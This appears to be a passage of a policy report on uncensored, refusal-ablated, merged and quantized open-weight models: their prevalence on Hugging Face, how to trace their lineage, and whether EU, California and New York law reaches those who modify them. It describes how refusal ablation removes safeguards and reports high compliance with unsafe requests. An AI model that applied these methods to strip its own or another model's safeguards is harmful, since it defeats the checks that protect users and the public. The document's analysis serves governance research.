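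One such test, Patodiya's screen for broken files, takes about 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card, though it covers only programming and would not detect a change in refusals. A developer can test the quantized copies it publishes, but not the ones that other people will make later. Registries could test those, but none that Patodiya examined documented a functional test. In October 2026, two months after the test showed they were broken, Ollama's library was still distributing the five rebuilt files unchanged and without a warning.

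## How many such models circulate, and can their origin be traced?

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, had 3,273,389 public models on 26 November 2026, according to a security scan described by Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. About 7 percent (226,310) were in repositories with GGUF files, the usual format for quantized copies. A repository is a model's folder on the site and can hold several versions. The figure is only a rough guide to the number of quantized copies, because GGUF files can also hold unrounded weights and people publish quantized models in other formats.

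Merges are harder to count. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the relations among 1.86 million models and found merges much rarer than other kinds of derivative. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found merging about 35 times as common among language models as in computer vision, and the merged models were often more popular than their parents. Both studies rely on the relations that uploaders declare. A search for merges would probably miss Nemotron 3 Super and A.X K2, whose developers averaged checkpoints within their own training runs.

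### Models without refusals

Published counts of models without refusals range from about 6,000 to more than 15,000, mainly because the people counting them include different things.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched model names, tags and descriptions on Hugging Face for 18 terms such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak". After excluding models that do not generate text, it found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025, about 0.4 percent of the models on the site. The search terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock", which an uploader might use for a model that still has its safety training.

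The study then tested 20 of these models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0 percent, counting partial answers as compliance. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. GPT-5 graded the answers. In a sample of 300, its judgment of whether the model had complied matched the human grader's 99.7 percent of the time.

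The gap is large enough to show that these edits generally work, but the 80 percent figure does not apply to all 8,608 repositories. The selection favoured large, recent models and required each one to look modified, so it left out the doubtful cases that a keyword search includes.

A keyword search also misses unlabelled models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, give the example of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, whose page does not say whether it has safeguards but names a training dataset known to contain harmful content. They built a graph that links 17,104 Hugging Face models to one another and to their training data. Starting from 1,218 known uncensored models, they trained a program to extend the labels to other models through links such as fine-tuning, merging and compression.

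The program classed 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers tested 84 of these, chosen at random, and all were uncensored. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3.5 percent, or about 400 wrongly classed models. The test did not measure how many uncensored models the program missed.

Lin and colleagues also use a broader definition, which covers any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had them. Their total therefore includes unmodified models, such as the French company Mistral's base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has over 19 million downloads.

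Hugging Face listed over 6,000 refusal-ablated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The report also cites a finding by NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, that ablated models now outnumber models whose makers removed the safeguards in other ways.

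*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that more than 6,500 models had the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. Heretic is a program that automates refusal ablation. The count from ten months earlier was higher, at 8,608, probably because it covered 18 terms in names, tags and descriptions instead of only three tags.

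The highest count of ablated models comes from an Estonian company, whose catalogue lists over 15,000 from more than 3,600 accounts. The count includes repackaged copies and models fine-tuned after ablation. Even this count is less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face.

All these figures count repositories, so they overstate the number of separate edits. If one person removes a model's refusals and three others publish quantized copies of the result, a search finds four repositories. Such copies are common, since more than half of the 8,608 repositories were GGUF packages.

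### What downloads measure

The 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, not many more than the 38.4 million of a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Repositories from a few accounts received most of the 43.1 million.

| Accounts in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Share of repositories | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Most active account | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| Top 5 | – | 60.6% |
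| Top 10 | – | 76.8% |
| Top 20 | 54% | 85.8% |

The study's abstract attributes the 60 percent share to the top 5 percent of accounts (65 accounts), but its results show that the top five accounts hold that share. Most of the large publishers appear to be individuals or small teams who convert and upload models in bulk. The most active account has 1,593 repositories and seems to belong to one person.

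Downloads on Hugging Face as a whole are also concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. A sample of 2,875 of the most popular models, about 0.15 percent of those on the site, accounted for half of all downloads. Among models created in the last year of that period, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek. Many users therefore get their copy from an intermediary rather than the original developer.

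The two studies' download figures are not comparable. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used the site's public counters, which showed nothing for 837 of its repositories. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used internal data that counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. Even that stricter count differs from the number of users, because a person who downloads a model to a new cloud machine every day for 30 days adds 30 downloads, while a company that downloads it once and sells access to thousands of people adds one.

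Some downloads are automated. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads OPT-125M, a small 2022 model, during its software tests. To reduce the effect of such downloads, the main analysis in *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

Hugging Face's download counters also miss activity on other platforms. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. Hugging Face also cannot tell whether someone who downloads a model uses it every day or never opens it. Downloads are a reasonable guide to which models attract attention, but they do not show how many people use a model or for what.

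### Paid access

Some people use these models without downloading anything. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web-based AI applications and found 52 that ran on uncensored models, offering services such as erotic role-play, unrestricted chat and help with hacking. At least a quarter of the open models behind these applications were used in breach of their licences. Large commercial platforms offered few such models. In October 2025, the keyword study found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models.

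*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a more openly commercial example, Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California. On 31 August 2026, the company launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model earlier that month. Abliteration advertises its version for offensive cyber work and for testing other AI systems. A spokesperson said that the model still will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

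The company says on its website that the edit leaves the model's reasoning and coding ability unchanged. Young's measurements suggest this is roughly true on average but not for every edit.

The base model is capable. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. Abliteration's service is the kind of hosting Hadley had described for models too large to run at home. A count of repositories or downloads could leave out a model hosted this way even if it had many users.

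### What the hub allows

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily break this rule, because the rule concerns what a model is designed for. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the terms, says uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk of others misusing their content. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. According to ConductAtlas, it may also act case by case on models that do not clearly fall into a prohibited category, but the clause gives no criteria.

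Hugging Face has removed such models inconsistently. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another refusal-ablated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting certain conditions. Other accounts openly marketed models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Lin and colleagues write that the company acts on uncensored models only when users report them.

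GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, also judges projects in context under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, including how their makers market them. This lets a platform treat a security researcher's tool differently from a criminal's. But an uploader can often avoid a rule about marketing by changing the description without changing the weights. Hugging Face acknowledges in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that moderation gets harder as models become able to produce more kinds of content.

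Removing a model from one site may only move it to another. After Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models that imitate real people, its users organised to preserve them by copying them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* documents these copies. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the ablation tool Heretic, told NPR that he is working to keep it available if platforms start taking down ablated models.

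Hugging Face may also soon have a new owner. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, and promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer. The sale is not complete, although Stokel-Walker refers to Hugging Face's "purchase by Nvidia". On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

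### What uploaders declare

Someone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can name the model it came from and say whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. These entries form a family tree. For IBM's Granite 3.1, Laufer and colleagues found 146 derivatives across five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model (five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies), and only two of these, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own.

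Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30 percent of models name a parent. They also report that over 60 percent have no documentation, whereas Laufer and colleagues found a model card, the page where an uploader describes a model, for 67 percent. Laufer and colleagues requested the card of every model, so their figure is probably the better measure of how many cards exist. But some cards contain almost nothing (the shortest has 11 characters), and about 30 percent of derivatives have cards with wording that suggests software wrote them.

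The number of recorded links is also a poor estimate of the number of derivatives. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot with 1.86 million models and 3.02 million parent-child links. If only 30 percent of the models had a listed parent, those models would average more than five parents each. Since merges are rare, the dataset probably records many links more than once.

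Declared information can also be wrong. Laufer and colleagues compared licences in 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the child had a different licence in 15 percent. Most changes were from restrictive to permissive licences. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the original agreement. When Gemma derivatives have a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such a condition. Someone who reads only the derivative's page may not know that the original developer set limits on its use.

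Some uploaders lie about what a file is. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) describes mass impersonation of models on Hugging Face. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network and worked only for the attacker. The scan that Faisal describes found five GGUF repositories with a hidden Windows trojan, two of them advertised as "uncensored" models. People had downloaded the five 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available on Ollama. Five repositories out of more than three million is very few, but the case shows that a model's name and download count are poor evidence of its origin.

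### Why merges complicate ancestry

A fine-tuned or quantized model has one parent, so anyone with complete records can trace it back to a single original. A merge has two or more parents, any of which may also be a merge. If every model in a line combines two others, the newest can have 32 different ancestors five generations back. Some lineages on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep, though most of their links are not merges.

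Researchers often simplify the problem by leaving out some parents. Laufer and colleagues excluded merges from their analysis of inherited traits so that every model would have at most one parent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits downloads to original developers by following only the first parent listed on a model's page.

Tracing a merged model only through its first listed parent can miss the parent that matters. If someone merges a maths model with an uncensored one and lists the maths model first, the trace leads to the maths model's developer, even though the merge's willingness to answer harmful requests came from the uncensored model. Uploaders can list parents in any order, so the first one may not have contributed most of the weights.

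### Inferring ancestry from the weights

When records are missing, a model's weights can sometimes show where it came from. Fine-tuning changes weights so little that a fine-tuned model remains a near-perfect match for its base. Two models trained from different random starting points match far less closely, so a near-perfect match is strong evidence of shared ancestry.

The same reasoning works for a simple merge. In the four-weight example used earlier, the maths model's weights were (1.4, 2.0, −0.7, 0.6) and the code model's were (1.2, 2.6, −1.5, 0.5). Suppose an investigator finds a model with weights (1.3, 2.3, −1.1, 0.55) and suspects that it combines the two. If so, a single number α should satisfy

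merged = α × maths + (1 − α) × code

for every weight. The second weight gives 2.3 = 2.0α + 2.6(1 − α), so α is 0.5. The other three weights also give 0.5. With billions of weights, this agreement could not be a coincidence. If one parent were missing or wrong, different weights would give different values of α. TIES and DARE choose changes weight by weight, so they need different tests.

Other changes leave distinct patterns that show up when an investigator compares the weights with those of the original model. After plain rounding, each weight is within half a rounding step of its original value. The simplest form of refusal ablation subtracts r(rᵀW) from each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, so the changes to these matrices all lie along the same direction r. A ROME edit changes only one matrix. Later fine-tuning obscures all of these patterns.

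Even a close match shows only that two models are related, not which came first. Upload dates can help, but someone may have uploaded the older model later, and Hugging Face gives every model from before March 2022 the same creation date. Checking every pair among 3.27 million models would take more than five trillion comparisons, so an investigator has to narrow the search first, for example to models with the same architecture.

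Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder its neurons, which doesn't change its behaviour but makes a direct comparison of weights fail. Horwitz and colleagues argue that methods for mapping model families should avoid this problem where possible, for instance by comparing models whose neurons are in the same order or by testing how models respond to the same inputs.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method meant to recover whole family trees. The test set has five trees of seven to nine models each, built from Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned every descendant themselves on tasks such as maths and summarising, to a depth of two or three generations. None of the trees contains a merge. Good results on such small, simple trees would not show that the method works on a family with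 thousands of members, missing ancestors and several kinds of change.

Some methods can also detect a type of modification without identifying a parent. Ma and colleagues extracted refusal directions that can reveal an uncensored task vector, but these missed a model whose makers had removed its refusals by further training. Lin and colleagues' graph method would detect such a model if its page listed a harmful dataset or an uncensored parent, but could miss it if the page were blank.

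Knowing a model's relatives helps to predict its behaviour, but not always its safety. Horwitz and colleagues studied a family of 17,500 Mistral derivatives, of which only 300 had a score on one version of TruthfulQA. They estimated other models' scores by averaging those of their closest relatives, which worked surprisingly well. However, an ablated model is only one step from its parent in the family tree, and may score almost the same on such a benchmark while answering requests that the parent refuses.

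Outsiders can't make any of the weight comparisons for a service like Abliteration's unless the company publishes its weights. They can send the same prompts to the service and to a suspected parent model and compare the answers, but ablation, quantization and a hidden system prompt can each change how a model replies. Tracing was unnecessary for GLM-5.3 because the company named the model it had started from.

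## Do legal compute thresholds reach merged and edited models?

Abliteration's model is known to come from GLM-5.3, but it is less clear whether the company took on any of a developer's legal duties by removing the model's refusals. In the EU, the answer depends on guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. In California and New York, it depends on how much computing power a developer has itself used.

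### The Commission's test for modifiers

The AI Act recognises that modifying a general-purpose AI model can produce a new one, but it does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission uses a general test and a numerical criterion to decide this. Under the general test, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes the idea from EU product law, where an overhaul meant to change a product's original performance, purpose or type can make it a new product.

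The one-third criterion is meant to make the general test easier to apply. If a modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the Commission expects the change to be significant. Such a change has probably used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and companies that build on the model need to know about it. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change the risk.

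Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission lets them use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The threshold based on 10^23 FLOP can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. For a 70-billion-parameter model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, it lowers the threshold from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a modifier would reach by training on about 80 billion tokens. Estimating a refusal direction would still take seven orders of magnitude less compute than that.

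The Commission set the threshold as a fraction rather than a fixed number because processing the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. "Modifications typically involve training the model on some amount of additional data," it writes. Averaging and plain rounding use no data, and refusal ablation needs only a few hundred prompts. The compute used for these changes does not show how much the model's behaviour has changed.

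Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission names merging and quantization among the ways a provider may develop its own model, and treats everything the provider does after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. So Nvidia did not create a second model in the Commission's sense when it averaged checkpoints to make Nemotron 3 Super. If an outsider averages published weights, the rules for modifiers apply instead, and they mention neither merging nor quantization.

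### Is the one-third criterion the only route?

The Commission calls the criterion "indicative" and writes that each case needs its own assessment. This implies that a modifier could become a provider with far less compute if the change were significant in some other way. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, also concludes that compute is not the only possible trigger.

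The European Commission's own FAQ gives a different impression. The Commission writes there that modifiers rarely become providers, and the only case it names is a change that uses more than a third of the original compute. It adds that the vast majority of developers can therefore build on existing models without much regulatory burden. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* likewise reported that modifiers come under the rules only if they pass that threshold.

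The guidelines are the better authority, because the Commission wrote the FAQ to explain them. However, the Commission is more explicit about exceptions elsewhere in the guidelines. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video, but it states that a model below that number can still qualify and a model above it might not. The section on modifiers has no such statement, and no example of a modifier who becomes a provider without reaching one third. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the AI Act means.

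The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. These later dates are probably mistakes, because the 10^23 criterion the firm describes is the one from 2025, and the Commission was still offering the same documents for download in late August 2026.

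### What the general test could catch

If the general test applies on its own, refusal ablation would rarely meet it through generality or capabilities, because it usually changes a model's average test scores only slightly. A merge might meet it, since one merged model gained nine points on code, but the Commission does not define how large a change has to be. A single knowledge edit or a good 4-bit copy leaves general ability almost unchanged.

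The remaining criterion is systemic risk, which the AI Act defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model outside that category has no systemic risk in the legal sense, so an edit cannot increase it. Removing the refusals from a model with 8 billion parameters could make it comply with most harmful requests without counting as a change under this part of the test. Refusals are not a capability, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

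The argument is stronger for a model that has systemic risk. The definition covers foreseeable harm to public health and safety, and a model that stops refusing requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks makes such harm more likely. A company that advertises its edited version for offensive cyber work has arguably also changed the model's purpose, and that change matters in the product law that the Commission cites.

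Two passages in the guidelines complicate this argument. A developer cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by citing its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing a risk that is still present. Removing the safeguards therefore leaves the model in the same category, though it could increase the risk. The Commission also justifies moving duties to the modifier by saying that the original provider could not have foreseen the change. But researchers described refusal ablation in 2024, and any developer can test its model without refusals before releasing the weights. By that reasoning, the original provider should include ablation in its risk assessment.

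Of the changes covered here, refusal ablation of a systemic-risk model probably has the best chance of meeting the general test. The Commission's wording allows it to treat the modifier as a provider, but the modifier could cite the Commission's FAQ as a good reason to object.

### Counting the compute in a merge

Merging is the only low-compute change that could have a large compute count under the Commission's rules. The AI Act presumes systemic risk based on a model's cumulative training compute, and an annex to the guidelines explains what to include when estimating it. For a model made by merging or averaging weights, the estimate should include the compute used to train the original weights.

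Suppose two models each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which puts both below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If someone averages their weights, the merged model's cumulative training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even though nobody has done any further training. Adding the compute together is sensible, because otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by training two models separately and merging them.

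In most merges, however, the parents are fine-tuned versions of one base model. Let b be the compute used to pre-train the base, and f₁ and f₂ the compute used for the two fine-tunes. The total could be either of these:

base counted once: b + f₁ + f₂

base counted for each parent: 2b + f₁ + f₂

If b is 6 × 10^24 and each fine-tune takes 4.2 × 10^18, the first formula gives almost exactly 6 × 10^24 and the second gives 1.2 × 10^25. The choice of formula determines whether the law presumes systemic risk, and the guidelines do not address that choice.

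Counting the base once fits the text better. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the pre-training run happened only once. Counting it for each parent would also give absurd results. Averaging a model with an exact copy of itself returns the same weights but would double the total. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so on that count a merge of 14 fine-tuned versions would cross the threshold, although such merges usually bring only small gains.

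The counting rule therefore has little effect on ordinary merges. If the parents share a base, the total barely rises. Merging parents with different bases adds their compute together, but the merge is much less likely to work because the two networks' internal units are arranged differently.

If a merged model does exceed the threshold, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The provider of a merge at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a reasonable case, since the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and merging mostly recombines what the parent models can already do.

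Under the annex, a developer who distills several models into one, by training it to imitate them, does not have to count the compute used to train those models. Distillation can therefore add far less to the official total than merging the same models, even though merging often produces the weaker model. In the FusionEval experiments, distillation preserved skills that merging lost.

### Whose compute modified the model?

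The cumulative total determines whether a merged model is presumed to have systemic risk. Under the one-third criterion, whether the person who merged it becomes its provider depends instead on the compute "used for the modification". If someone merges model B into model A, that compute could include only the arithmetic of the merge, or also the training of model B.

| Change to a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Only the operation itself counts | The other parent's training also counts |
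|---|---|---|
| Merge with an independently trained model of the same size and compute | 2 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Merge with a fine-tuned version of the same base, base not counted again | 2 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^18 |
| Merge with a fine-tuned version of the same base, base counted again | 2 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^24 |
| One knowledge edit | 9 × 10^15 | No other parent |
| Estimating a refusal direction | 4 × 10^15 | No other parent |
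| Rounding every weight | 1 × 10^11 | No other parent |

The one-third threshold for this model is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Merging two independently trained models exceeds it if model B's training compute counts, but otherwise no merge will, because merging itself uses almost no training compute.

The Commission uses "training compute" in two senses, which supports leaving model B's compute out of the count in most cases. For a model without systemic risk, the term covers only compute that directly contributes to updating that model's weights. Training model B updated B's weights and affected A's only through the later merge. The instruction to include the compute behind combined weights appears only in the annex's account of cumulative compute, which applies to models with systemic risk and to deciding whether a model has it.

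One argument for counting model B is that the Commission justifies the one-third criterion partly by the amount of new data behind a change, and a merge brings in the effects of all the data used to train B. But B's own provider should already have published a summary of that data. Counting B would also ignore how much of it the merge uses. A merged model that is 99 percent A and 1 percent B behaves almost exactly like A, yet it would pass the threshold as easily as an equal average of the two.

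The criterion also assumes that there is a single "original model". Suppose models A and B each have 70 billion parameters. Training A on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training B on 2 trillion took 8.4 × 10^23. Merging them produces the same file whichever one counts as the original, but B adds only 13 percent to A's compute, which is under one third, while A adds 750 percent to B's.

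Leaving model B out creates a different problem, because someone could merge two independently trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP into one that the law presumes to have systemic risk, yet be far below the criterion for becoming its provider. It would be odd to hold the original developers responsible for a merged model they never made or released. The general test could make the person who merged the models the provider, because a move from below the systemic-risk line to above it looks like a significant change in systemic risk. It might also be simpler to treat that person as the developer of a new model than as the modifier of an old one. The guidelines do not discuss either solution.

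None of this helps with the merges that most affect safety. If the base counts only once, merging in an uncensored version of the same model adds only the small amount of compute used to remove the refusals. Refusal ablation, knowledge editing and quantization involve no second parent model, so the dispute doesn't affect them, and they stay far below the one-third threshold.

### What a modifier would have to do

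Becoming a provider would make little difference to most people who publish modified models. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world who place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. Uploading a model to a public repository can count, and the provider is then the uploader, not the company running the repository. But many people who upload uncensored models appear to be individuals, and those who do it purely as a hobby could argue that it is not a commercial activity.

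A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. For a model without systemic risk, the provider must document the change for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy for any new training data, and publish a summary of that data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A merge or plain rounding may involve no new training data to report.

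Models are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative if they are released free of charge, with public weights, under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them. The remaining duties concern copyright and training data. Someone who ablated an open model without systemic risk and released it on these terms could therefore be a provider with very little to do. A company that sells access to an ablated model would not qualify for the exemption.

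A modifier's duties are much heavier when the original model has systemic risk. If the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, the Commission presumes that the new model has systemic risk too, and the open-source exemption does not apply. The modifier must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A publisher that set out to remove a safeguard would struggle to show that it was reducing the risk. The most demanding duties would fall on the modifiers who can do the most harm, but only if they count as providers under the general test.

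Responsibility is also unclear when a modifier does not become a provider. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, except perhaps when the modifier markets the model under its own name. The firm notes that modifiers have no duty to tell the original provider what they have changed, and it recommends contracts that require them to. Such contracts are practical for a company with a few licensees, but much less so for an open-weight model that anyone can download. Orrick's reading also fits poorly with the Commission's definition of a model's lifecycle, which includes only changes made by the provider or on its behalf. More likely, nobody has to document the change.

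Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not explain whether to add up the compute from several modifications made by the same person over time. The firm advises modifiers to keep a running total. This could matter for fine-tuning but hardly matters for changes that use almost no compute, since thousands of them together would not come close to the one-third threshold.

### Enforcement in the EU

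The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from companies that build on other developers' models, so it could learn of a modified model from someone who has used it.

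As of October, the Commission's rules on how long it has to impose a fine were still in draft. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart a five-year limit, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect in July, but none of the changes that Mayer Brown lists affects the test for modifiers. Most concern high-risk AI systems and the labelling of AI-generated content.

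Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from April 2024, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Someone who modified that model today and became the provider of a new model would probably not get the extra time, because the new model would have reached the market after the cut-off date.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers fewer developers than the EU rules, and its treatment of those who modify models is less open to dispute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law's text, as given in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer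 or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

The duties fall on a frontier developer, a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to do so. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and removes its refusals. The edited copy is arguably still a frontier model, because its weights come from that training run. But the person who edited it used perhaps 10^18 operations, and so is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law.

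The law adds the compute of the original training run to that of later modifications. This rule helps decide whether a model is a frontier model, but it does not mean that someone who modifies another company's model has used the compute that company spent training it.

The statute has no rule on combining weights. A company that separately trained two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and then merged them would have used 1.2 × 10^26 in total and might become a frontier developer. An outsider who downloaded and merged the same two models would not become one. California thus avoids the EU's puzzle for most merges by counting the compute a person has used rather than the compute that went into the model.

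SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before they release a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, regardless of how much compute the modification used. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A large developer that released an ablated or merged version of its own frontier model might therefore have to report on it. The duty would not apply if someone else made the same change.

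Developers must also report certain critical safety incidents, including unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. If the developer published the weights under a licence that allows modification, it would be hard to call a change unauthorised. If the licence prohibited removing safeguards, the developer might have to report the incident, but the person who made the change would not.

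New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will have almost the same definitions as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and its definition of a frontier developer, so a person who only edits a downloaded model falls outside that definition too.

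The original RAISE Act also covered models that a developer had made by distilling a frontier model, which can take much less compute than training one from scratch. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped this provision, along with the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute. The distillation rule would not have covered merging or refusal ablation, but it was an attempt to regulate models that get a frontier model's abilities with less compute.

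The amended act sets penalties for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in New York without filing the required disclosure statement. This clause is worded more broadly than the rest of the act, but only large frontier developers have a duty to file, so it probably does not create a duty for anyone else, such as someone who hosts an ablated frontier model there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York Department of Financial Services' power to make rules under the act as broad. Even so, a regulation could not easily treat someone who has trained nothing as a person who has trained a frontier model.

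### Two American rules that did not last

An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, addressed modified models more directly. Its term "covered model derivative" included copies of a covered model that had undergone post-training changes other than fine-tuning. Refusal ablation, knowledge editing and quantization would all fit that description, and the bill set no minimum amount of compute for such changes.

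The bill placed the resulting duties on the original developer, which would have had to report, for example, safety incidents affecting its model or any derivative it controlled. A developer does not control a copy that a stranger has downloaded and edited, so this reporting duty would not have covered most of the models on Hugging Face. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, then wrote SB 53, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as a step back from direct mandates towards transparency and reporting. SB 53 has no category for derivatives.

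In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempted weights that a developer had already published. It would have restricted who could obtain the weights of a closed model, but not what people did with an open one. The department withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

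California's definitions could still change. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to them every year, taking into account technical developments and the views of the open-source community, among others. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a model or developer is covered. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The review covers the definitions of frontier developer and frontier model, but changing the 10^26 threshold would not bring in people who modify a model without training it.

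## Are steering vectors, run-time adapters and system prompts modifications in law?

A person can change how a model behaves without editing its published weights file by adding a steering vector to the model's activations while it runs, loading an adapter with the model, or putting written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. These methods can have the same results as editing the file, but it is unclear whether any of them legally counts as modifying the model.

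### How steering works

Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + m × v

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and m sets the strength. A negative m pushes the model away from the trait that v represents.

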